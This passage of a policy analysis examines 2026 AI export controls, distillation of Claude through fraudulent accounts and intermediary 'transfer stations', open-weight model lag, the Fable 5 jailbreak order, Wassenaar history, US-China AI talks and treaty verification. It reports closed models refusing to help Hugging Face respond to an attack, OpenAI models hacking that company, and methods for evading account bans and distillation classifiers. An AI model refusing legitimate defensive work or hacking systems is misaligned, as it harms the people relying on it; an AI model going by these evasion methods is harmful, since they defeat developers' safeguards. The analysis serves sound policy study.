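Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license, or they may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these arrangements are contestable. The threat could work even if those claims are wrong, because a data center that cannot buy new chips soon becomes uncompetitive.

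The government's record with the Singapore company Megaspeed is discouraging. Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, and US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Commerce began investigating the company in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to it, and US agents inspected it with Singapore's police. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Lutnick may have delayed the restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China.

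If that is what happened, the delay had little to do with missing legal powers, and a new rule would not prevent another delay. It may therefore matter that other parts of the government pushed for the rule, although BIS still has to enforce it. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan was unprecedented.

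The United States has also loosened some chip controls. In January 2026, BIS ended its presumption of denial for sales to China of chips in the H200's class and began judging applications case by case, if the exporter meets certain conditions (BIS, 2026). A Chinese company might therefore be allowed to buy chips for use in China that are as good as some it can no longer easily rent in Malaysia. BIS has not published an estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad*, 2026), so no one outside the government can say how much the remote-access rule might take away.

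### Accounts in other people's names

The leading American developers had restricted Chinese customers before any government told them to. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its own ban to companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in China or another unsupported country. A Chinese company's majority-owned subsidiary in Singapore could no longer use Anthropic's Claude models, even though Singapore is a supported country.

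Developers enforce these bans mainly by closing accounts, which is a weak penalty for someone who has thousands of them. According to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese AI companies use a gray market of "transfer stations", intermediaries that pass a customer's requests to an American model and return the answers. The developer sees the intermediary's account and may see no sign of the customer. The Chinese companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share, and their software switches to another route when a developer blocks one.

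Anthropic says Moonshot AI secretly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. Some of these requests contained users' sensitive data. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Developers find this kind of use hard to detect because each account averaged only five or six requests per day, about what an ordinary office worker might send.

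Alibaba, the Chinese technology company behind the Qwen models, was apparently much less careful. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted almost 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts at the peak of Alibaba's campaign. At an average of around 850 exchanges a day, each account would have looked suspicious on its own.

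The agencies advise developers to look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one person could generate. These checks would probably catch accounts like Alibaba's but miss most of Moonshot's. To find those, a developer has to show that apparently separate accounts are connected. Anthropic attributed earlier campaigns by matching internet addresses, request metadata, and infrastructure, according to Particle News' *Anthropic alleges DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax ran 24,000 fake accounts*. The agencies also want developers and cloud companies to compare their records, since a copier who spreads its requests across several providers may look harmless to each of them.

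### Copying a model through its answers

Most of these accounts were used for distillation. In February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic said that Chinese companies were copying their models this way, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, starting with *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

| Accused company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
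|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Before February 23, 2026 | More than 16 million, over 13 million of them by MiniMax | About 24,000 |
| Alibaba | April 22 to June 5, 2026 | 28.8 million | More than 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | More than 151 million | More than 3,500 |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | More than 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |

The two counts for Alibaba overlap. If both are complete, at least 122 million exchanges occurred after June 5, so the campaign grew greatly around the time Anthropic publicly accused the company in late June. Anthropic may also have traced more traffic to Alibaba later. In either case, Anthropic's bans had not kept Alibaba out.

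*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Anthropic also accused SenseTime in September. Tian called the accusations a "kick away the ladder" tactic driven by anxiety about losing technological dominance, and pointed out that distillation is common throughout the industry. Anthropic agrees that it is common and often legitimate, but objects to the false accounts and to rivals copying Claude without permission, which Tian's comments do not address. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment when the article was published.

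Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, and outsiders cannot check its attributions without its records. The September advisory supports the accusations, naming six Chinese companies and claiming that their government probably knew. But the agencies made at least one error, listing GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, although neither was released until later in 2025. The error is a reason to be careful with the advisory's details, though it does not disprove the campaigns.

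The benefit of the copying is also uncertain. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures do not measure its role in China's AI sector as a whole. Billions of copied tokens are a tiny share of the 15.5 trillion Moonshot used to train Kimi K2, but they could still have a large influence because a developer can use them late in training to teach particular skills. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had greatly improved the reasoning of several small models by training them on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its R1 model. Anthropic attributes 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, almost 30 times as many.

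Copying would be a way around the June order if Fable 5's answers helped train a Chinese model. The agencies say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with a classifier meant to detect distillation, which apparently failed at least in part. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) mentions one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model, probably the same one.

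All the campaigns Anthropic found targeted models on general sale, not Mythos, which only named organizations could use. This suggests that limiting access to a short list of known customers is harder to get around than banning a nationality. But this isn't certain, because a campaign run through a partner's own account might go unnoticed, and a small group did get into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it.

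### How far behind open-weight models are

Even a restriction that nobody evades loses its purpose when someone publishes the weights of a model that is just as good. Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models in time. If today's best open-weight model matches the best closed model from about three months ago, it is about three months behind.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, AI researcher and author Sebastian Raschka (2026) used benchmark scores collected by the company Artificial Analysis to estimate that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3, 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 16), the research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated a gap of six to seven months in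 cybersecurity.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things on different dates. Raschka's covers general ability, and stronger open models may have appeared in the seven weeks between the two estimates. Breaking into a system takes a long series of correct steps, so a model that is slightly less reliable at each step can do much worse overall. A model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes 20 steps in a row about 36% of the time, compared with about 12% for a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time.

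Distillation may be another reason. Closed models answer most questions about mathematics or programming, but developers block many requests about hacking. Someone distilling Fable 5 would get a weaker model's answers to those requests. This would make hacking harder to copy than other skills, though neither estimate tests this.

The lag also varies within cybersecurity. GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, was reportedly almost as good as Mythos at finding vulnerabilities only months after Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview. Finding a flaw is easier than building a working attack on it, and an average over many tasks doesn't show that difference. Both estimates describe the best available open model, and an attacker still needs enough computing power to run it. A very large model won't fit on a laptop, but a criminal group can rent a server.

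### What eighteen days bought

A restriction denies foreigners an ability for the time it stays in force or until they can get an equal ability elsewhere, whichever is shorter. If the June order had stayed in force and open-weight models had been as far behind then as in the later estimates, the calculation for Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, would be:

- With a three-month lag, an equal open-weight model would have appeared around September 9, or 89 days after the order.
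- With a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, an equal model would have appeared between December 9 and January 9, or 180 to 211 days after the order.

Lutnick withdrew the order after 18 days, which is about a fifth of the time available under the general estimate and a tenth or less under the cybersecurity estimate.

These figures assume that the order protected an ability foreigners could not already get. Anthropic says other public models, including a Chinese one, could already do what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do with their technique. If those models could do everything the technique made possible, the lag was zero and the order did not delay foreign attackers. If officials were right that the technique unlocked Fable 5's full hacking ability, the order delayed them by 18 days at most. Anthropic also used those days to train the classifier that blocks the technique,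 so the delay might have led to a lasting improvement, although a developer can train a classifier without taking its model offline.

A longer order would soon have lost much of its effect anyway because American developers compete with one another. Twenty-seven days after the order, foreign customers could have switched to GPT-5.6, which rivaled Mythos Preview at exploiting software flaws. Officials would have had to restrict GPT-5.6 too, and then the next such model. An equal open-weight model was not due until much later. Attackers using GPT-5.6 would still have faced OpenAI's safeguards, whereas users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

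Limits on chips and copying, unlike a suspension, can lengthen the lag itself. If stopping distillation set Moonshot back by a month, every American closed model would keep its lead for a month longer. A suspension gains time for only one model, and foreign customers lose access to that model. The rule on rented chips could therefore eventually matter more than the June order, but only if it slows Chinese developers by more than their own progress makes up.

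### What defenders could do with the time

A delay helps defenders if they can use the strong model to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. The restrictions of 2026 varied widely in how well they gave defenders access while keeping attackers out.

| Restriction | Length | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's limits on Mythos Preview, until it released Fable 5 | 63 days (April 7 to June 9) | Glasswing partners |
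| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 18 days (June 12 to 30) | Nobody outside Anthropic for two weeks, then approved US organizations, for Mythos 5 only |
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | 13 days (June 26 to July 9) | About 20 approved customers at first, then more |

Under Project Glasswing, defenders had nine weeks with a model that the public could not use. In that time, a software company could have searched its code for flaws, fixed them and sent the updates to customers. Some hospitals and power stations would need longer, because they have to test an update for months before installing it on equipment that must not fail.

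The June order gave defenders far less time. For its first two weeks, it cut off their access to the models too. American organizations on Lutnick's list then had Mythos 5 for four days before the order ended, so even they lost more time than they gained.

The loss mattered less for routine work, because defenders could still use Claude Opus 4.8, which found the same flaws as Fable 5 in Anthropic's comparison. But Opus 4.8 was a poor substitute for finding the hard flaws that only the strongest models can find, and those flaws are the reason to give defenders early access. Attackers who had already found such a flaw lost nothing and gained two more weeks in which defenders were less likely to find it.

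The extra time helped defenders abroad least. No European bank had received Mythos by June 16, ten weeks after Anthropic gave it to the first partners. If open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, those banks had already lost about a third of their time to prepare.

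## What agreements between states exist

The United States and China each wrote their own restrictions on AI models in 2026. By contrast, most large exporting countries use the Wassenaar Arrangement to agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control. The arrangement is the nearest precedent for coordinated export controls on AI.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement dates from 1996 and has 42 members, including the United States, Japan, India and almost all EU countries. It replaced CoCom, a Cold War committee through which the United States and its allies kept technology from the Soviet bloc. Russia has been a member of the new arrangement from the start.

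China is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. It held five rounds of talks with the group in the early 2000s, the last in 2008, according to The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026). If China applied now, any one of the 42 members could block its admission. Members must also have effective export controls and follow international nonproliferation norms, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*.

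Members keep two lists, one of weapons and one of dual-use goods and technologies. Government experts discuss proposed changes during the year, and members meet in Vienna each December to adopt those that nobody opposes. Each government then writes the new entries into its own law. The commitments are political rather than legal, and according to the WTO, each member applies the controls at its own discretion.

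A member of the Wassenaar Arrangement can approve a sale that another member has refused. If Germany refused a German company a license to sell a listed machine tool to a buyer in Pakistan, Japan could still let a Japanese company make an essentially identical sale to the same buyer. Japan would only have to tell the other members about its approval if Germany had refused the sale in the previous three years. Under CoCom, any member could veto another member's sale of listed goods to a communist country. Governments were willing to accept such a veto from close allies during the Cold War, but not from a group that included Russia.

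The Wassenaar Arrangement restricts trade through its members' 42 separate licensing systems. It has no inspectors, and each member learns what the others have done mainly from their reports. Members have twice tried to control software in ways relevant to AI.

### Encryption in the 1990s

In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required companies to get a license from the State Department to export it. From 1992 the department quickly approved products with keys of up to 40 bits. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion (2^40) possible values, few enough for an intelligence agency to search. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

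Companies could check the key-length limit before they designed a product, as they can with the 10^26 threshold for model weights, but the limit went out of date quickly. In 1995 a French student broke a 40-bit key in eight days with borrowed workstations, and in 1997 a Berkeley student did it in three and a half hours. At the end of 1996 the Clinton administration moved control of most encryption exports to the Commerce Department and let companies export 56-bit encryption if they promised to build in a way for the government to recover keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

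A foreign bank that bought a legal American product could therefore not rely on it, and it had alternatives. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999. Volunteers in Europe also got hold of the American program PGP by scanning more than 6,000 printed pages of its source code, because the controls did not cover books. (Nobody could do this with a frontier model. At a thousand numbers to a page, a trillion weights would fill a billion pages.)

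The United States tried to address foreign competition by getting other countries to adopt limits similar to its own. In December 1998 the Wassenaar members agreed to control mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. The United States largely abandoned the policy in January 2000. Companies could then export consumer encryption of any strength to most countries after a single government review, and programmers could post source code online if they notified the government. The Wassenaar members dropped the 64-bit limit for mass-market products in December 2000.

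The courts had added to the pressure. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he needed an arms export license. He sued in 1995. A federal judge held that source code is speech, and in May 1999 an appeals panel agreed 2–1 that the licensing system unconstitutionally restrained it. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, that applications could wait indefinitely, and that applicants had no meaningful review in court. The appeals court withdrew the decision in order to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing, so the ruling never became binding precedent.

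An AI developer could make the same procedural complaints about an is-informed letter. Its free-speech argument would be weaker, at least for weights. The panel protected source code because programmers read it to exchange ideas, and nobody reads weights that way.

The controls delayed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary software for some years, as the intelligence agencies wanted. They also left many web servers accepting weak "export-grade" keys long after 2000, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick browsers into using those keys.

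### The 2013 control on intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar members added controls aimed at companies that sold hacking tools to repressive governments. The members defined "intrusion software" as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and then to extract data or make the device run outside instructions. The controls covered the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

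The European Union put the controls into force about a year later. The United States published a draft rule in May 2015 and received more than 260 comments, most of them hostile. Security researchers pointed out that the "technology for developing" intrusion software includes explanations of how to exploit a flaw, which researchers often have to send when they report a flaw to a software company. An American who found a flaw in a German company's product might have needed a license to warn the company. Explaining the flaw to an Indian colleague in the same office could have been a deemed export, also requiring a license. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licenses.

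BIS never adopted the draft, and in 2016 the United States asked the other members to renegotiate. Katie Moussouris, who ten years later read Amazon's report on Fable 5 for Anthropic, joined the American delegation as a technical expert. In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. They also narrowed the entry on software that operates intrusion tools so that it covers only software that commands and controls them. The American version took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

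The process took eight years, which is a long time in computer security and longer than ChatGPT has existed, but it produced a better rule than the first attempt. Attackers and defenders use the same techniques, so the members corrected the rule to consider why someone was sharing the information. AI developers now have the same difficulty with their safeguards. OpenAI's models hacked the company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that closed American models had refused to help his team respond to an attack, so it used an open Chinese one.

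### Matching controls outside the consensus

Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, consensus has been much harder to reach. Members have still made small changes, and the Wassenaar Arrangement announced updated lists after its December 2025 meeting. But a Russian veto blocked several additions, according to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute on arms and security. A growing number of states and the EU have responded by adopting the blocked entries themselves.

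In September 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licenses for quantum computers, some advanced chipmaking equipment and other items that like-minded governments had discussed. It waived the requirement for many exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. A government that copies the list gets easier trade with the United States, and no outsider can veto the arrangement. The EU grouped its own additions in a "500 series". Hamamoto's *Wassenaar Arrangement Under Strain* describes this and similar changes in Japan and the United Kingdom.

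These controls restrict exports as much as any Wassenaar entry does. They are quicker to adopt because only governments that already agree take part, which leaves out the governments the controls mainly target. That may be acceptable for quantum computers while the participants make the best machines. It would work less well for AI models, because Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight ones.

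### Talks between the United States and China

No group of states has adopted common limits on frontier models. Governments have set up several bodies that deal with the subject, but none can stop a developer from training a model or decide who may use it.

| Body | Members | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | The United States and China | Exchanges views on risks and benefits; is meant to carry warnings about serious incidents |
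| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Assesses the evidence each year |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all UN member states | Discusses policy once a year |
| Network of national AI institutes | Ten founding members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU | Compares methods and tests models jointly |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries at its launch, led by China | Promotes wider sharing of AI |

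The talks between Washington and Beijing matter most, because American and Chinese companies make nearly all the frontier models. Officials from the two countries had met once, in Geneva in May 2024 under President Biden, with little result. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a new round at their Beijing summit in May 2026, a month before the order against Anthropic. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argued the talks would help Washington learn about China's progress and weaknesses. Beijing can also learn the same things about the United States.

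On September 20, during a round of trade talks in Manhattan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that each country alert the other to AI incidents that affect national security. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under that trade process.

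Xi then made a state visit to Washington. On September 26 both governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements side by side. They are almost identical, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The presidents also agreed that their armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

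Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit between Trump and Xi ended without a formal AI agreement. On the morning of their meeting, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. A few hours later, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That could be useful even between rivals. For example, if both countries' testers measured hacking ability in the same way, each country would know what a warning from the other meant.

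Most of the alert channel has yet to be worked out. A week after Bessent's speech, neither government had explained who would staff it or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out. They also have not defined a serious incident. An AI system that escapes its developer's control and attacks hospitals in both countries would surely count. Washington would have been much less likely to report the Fable 5 jailbreak, because it feared that Chinese intelligence would exploit the model. A channel also works only if the other side is willing to answer. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defense minister, and Beijing declined.

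Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC that they thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. It is unclear whether this meeting replaced the dialogue session due in November or officials held one separately.

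The only commitment that would limit anything concerns military use. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said the next day that both presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Biden and Xi made a similar agreement about nuclear weapons in 2024. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged that AI stay under human control but does not mention a military agreement. Without a text, it is hard to know what Beijing accepted, and neither side has proposed a way to check. Even a firm commitment would leave both countries free to build any model and to sell or withhold it as they like.

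The talks have not slowed the export controls. BIS announced its rule on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting and put it into force on the day the presidents met. Bessent described the two policies as compatible. He told CNBC that the United States had to keep its lead in AI and that competition would not affect the military agreement.

### The UN bodies and the network of institutes

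The UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is loosely modeled on the UN's climate panel. Its experts summarize research on AI's risks and benefits but may not recommend particular policies, and the Assembly excluded military AI from their work. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and researchers together once a year, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Its chairs write a summary of each meeting.

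In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Trump told the Assembly in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The panel can still give governments a common account of the evidence. There was no such account in June, when the US government and Anthropic disagreed over a jailbreak. But the panel works on a yearly cycle and has no right to see unreleased models.

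China's alternative is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which opened in July 2026 without any major Western democracy. Beijing presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI rather than depend on a few American companies. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", which Roytburg reads as criticism of American export controls. The organization's members are therefore unlikely to support a treaty that restricts access unless they get something in return.

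The network of national AI safety and security institutes is more technical. Its ten founding members first met in San Francisco in November 2024. They are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In late 2025 the group renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

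The network has mainly produced joint tests. In the first, several institutes ran the same questions on one of Meta's open-weight models and found that small differences in setup could change the scores. Later rounds covered other languages and AI agents. Any agreement that depends on a model's abilities needs this work, because two governments cannot enforce a common limit if their tests disagree. But the network only shares methods and gives its members no right to test models. Britain's institute was a member in June 2026 and still lost access to Fable 5 along with every other foreign user.

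One binding treaty on AI exists. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization separate from the EU, opened it for signature in 2024. The treaty requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but lets them exempt activities that protect national security. It does not limit models' capabilities or foreign access to them.

### Treaty proposals and how inspectors would check them

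At the Security Council in September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that governments start small with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's promises, and then create a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI also asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Putting the ban before verification is open to question. The 1972 treaty banning all biological weapons did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret program for years despite having joined it.

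*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a fuller scheme, modeled partly on civil aviation. A new international organization would set minimum standards and certify countries whose regulators enforce them. It would audit the regulators, and each regulator would supervise its own country's companies. Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries or export AI chips to them. Export controls would then enforce a common, published standard, and a country could get them lifted by meeting it. The scheme could limit dangerous development if the standards were strict, but it depends on the largest markets joining and on auditors detecting regulators that only pretend to enforce the rules. It also doesn't cover military AI.

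The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, wants much tighter limits because its researchers believe that a superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the Diffusion Rule and in China's draft. Training Moonshot's Kimi K2 took about three times the proposed limit. The members would also ban research that makes such training more efficient, because it would let developers get around the cap.

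The treaty's inspectors would mainly watch chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, so 16 of them running at 40% of top speed would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. A developer using unmonitored chips within this limit therefore could not train a banned model in a useful amount of time.

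Governments can count new chips fairly easily because only a few factories make them. Chips already sold are harder to find, and 16 of them fit in two servers. Satellite images and electricity records can reveal a large secret data center but not a few racks in an office building, so the proposal also relies on intelligence services, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites.

Inspectors must also know what the declared chips are doing. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they are training. The developer would hand over a record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of it. If their results matched the fingerprints, the record would very likely be accurate. Repeating the whole run, which would take as much computation as training the model, would be unnecessary.

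Inspectors could check only a random sample of chips. If they examined 1% of all chips and a secret training run used 1,000 of them, the chance of missing every one would be 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. But this works only for chips on the inspectors' list. It also requires secure hardware that both sides trust, and a way to check a rival's training without learning its commercial or military secrets. Engineers have demonstrated parts of such a system, but no two governments have used one to check each other.

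This kind of verification suits limits on training better than limits on access. A training run uses thousands of chips and a lot of electricity for months, which inspectors can look for, but they cannot count the copies of a weights file.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were concerned that AI systems doing much of the research on their own successors could make progress too fast for safety testing to keep up.

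The letter sets no limits, and a government could agree to all of it without slowing the development of any model. Its signatories asked for the means to control the pace of development. Those means would take years to build, and no one could trust a treaty without them. The signatories know the technology better than most outsiders, but they cannot commit their employers. Neither the United States nor China has publicly put the pace of development on the agenda of their talks.

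## Whether national restrictions can replace an international agreement

With no agreement on frontier models, governments have relied on their own laws and their influence over companies. To replace an agreement, such measures would have to cover developers in every country that can build these models, let governments check on one another, and last long enough to have an effect. The table compares five measures on those points, and on whether companies can read the criteria, what companies can do if they object, and what incentives each measure creates for rival countries.

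| | Diffusion Rule (2025) | June 2026 order | GPT-5.6 request and voluntary review | China's draft (October 2026) | Rule on rented chips (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | US developers, and foreign ones that train on US chips | Anthropic | US developers that agree to take part | Chinese developers | Companies from China and other embargoed countries, through their suppliers |
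| Published criteria | Yes | No | No | Yes, but the top-ten test is vague | Yes |
| Checks on compliance | Mostly developers' own compute figures | Easy, because anyone could see that the models were offline | US officials only | Chinese officials, though anyone can count an open model's parameters | Data centers and chip sellers investigate customers |
| Duration | Repealed after 22 months without enforcement | 18 days, but Commerce can reimpose it | 13 days for GPT-5.6; no limit on the partner stage | No end date; still a draft | No end date |
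| Recourse | License application; public comments | License application, with a presumption of denial; narrow claims in court | Refusal, at the risk of retaliation | License application; public comments | License application; public comments |
| Effect on a rival's incentives | A reason to train its own models | A reason to copy the model or wait for an equal one | Almost none | Little, because hosted models and open weights stay available | A reason to make its own chips |

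None of these measures rewards a rival for limiting its own models. If China slowed its developers down, it would not get better chips in return. The measures also do not limit what the restricting country's own companies may train.

Each government also mainly checks companies it can already reach. Neither the United States nor China can confirm what laboratories in the other country are training. Chip controls have a similar weakness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that they depend on officials knowing who is using a chip after its sale and whether it has passed through a third country, but provide no way to find out. The November rule leaves most of that checking to suppliers.

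### The case for acting alone

A government acting alone can move quickly. Commerce took about a day to restrict Fable 5, while it took more than eight years for the Wassenaar members to agree on a workable control on hacking tools and for the United States to put it into law. According to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026), Jacob Helberg, the architect of Pax Silica, defended the brief curbs on Anthropic's models as a way to keep infrastructure safe. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), who criticize the order, accept in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* that a model like Mythos could give a hostile actor a real advantage against fragile financial systems if its guardrails failed.

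This is a good reason for a government to have an emergency power, but it does less to justify going without an agreement, since an agreement could let members suspend access in an emergency and explain why afterwards.

Governments can also enforce national restrictions with existing penalties. BIS can fine a company that ignores its rules, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges, whereas no international body can punish a developer. Kessler had this advantage in mind when he told Congress that companies knew what tools his agency had.

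However, the penalties deter only what the law forbids. Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as likely to have ties to the Chinese military, but export law did not stop the subsidiaries from buying. Spyware sellers have long used foreign subsidiaries to get around controls too. The Israeli company QuaDream set one up to reach European customers when Israel's export controls restricted it. The United States could close the Singapore gap by itself with stricter ownership rules, but dealing with a seller that moves to another country would be harder because that country's government would also have to act.

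The argument based on scarce inputs is stronger. Chhabra (2025), of Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the machines that make them was the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap in AI. His colleague Clark (2025) had asked Congress in June for tighter controls on computing power and export limits on certain model weights. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit from both measures.

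The MIT Center for International Studies argues that the United States cannot slow China substantially without help from the allies that make memory chips and chipmaking machines, including Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. So even the most powerful national restriction already depends on other governments' cooperation.

Critics also doubt how much the chip controls achieve. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers such as DeepSeek adapted by doing more with less computing power. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls raised Chinese costs but also encouraged efficient models. Graylin and Rosenwasser go further and say that three years of chip controls did not open a lasting gap and that the gap instead narrowed.

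The narrowing gap does not show that the controls failed, since it might have narrowed faster without them. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, to a majority in 2026. That figure reflects price and popularity as much as ability. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power. The controls probably delay Chinese developers, but Washington still has to decide how to use the extra time.

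National restrictions could be used to bargain for an international agreement. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Anthropic makes a related argument that export controls protect a lead in computing power that democracies can use to shape the rules.

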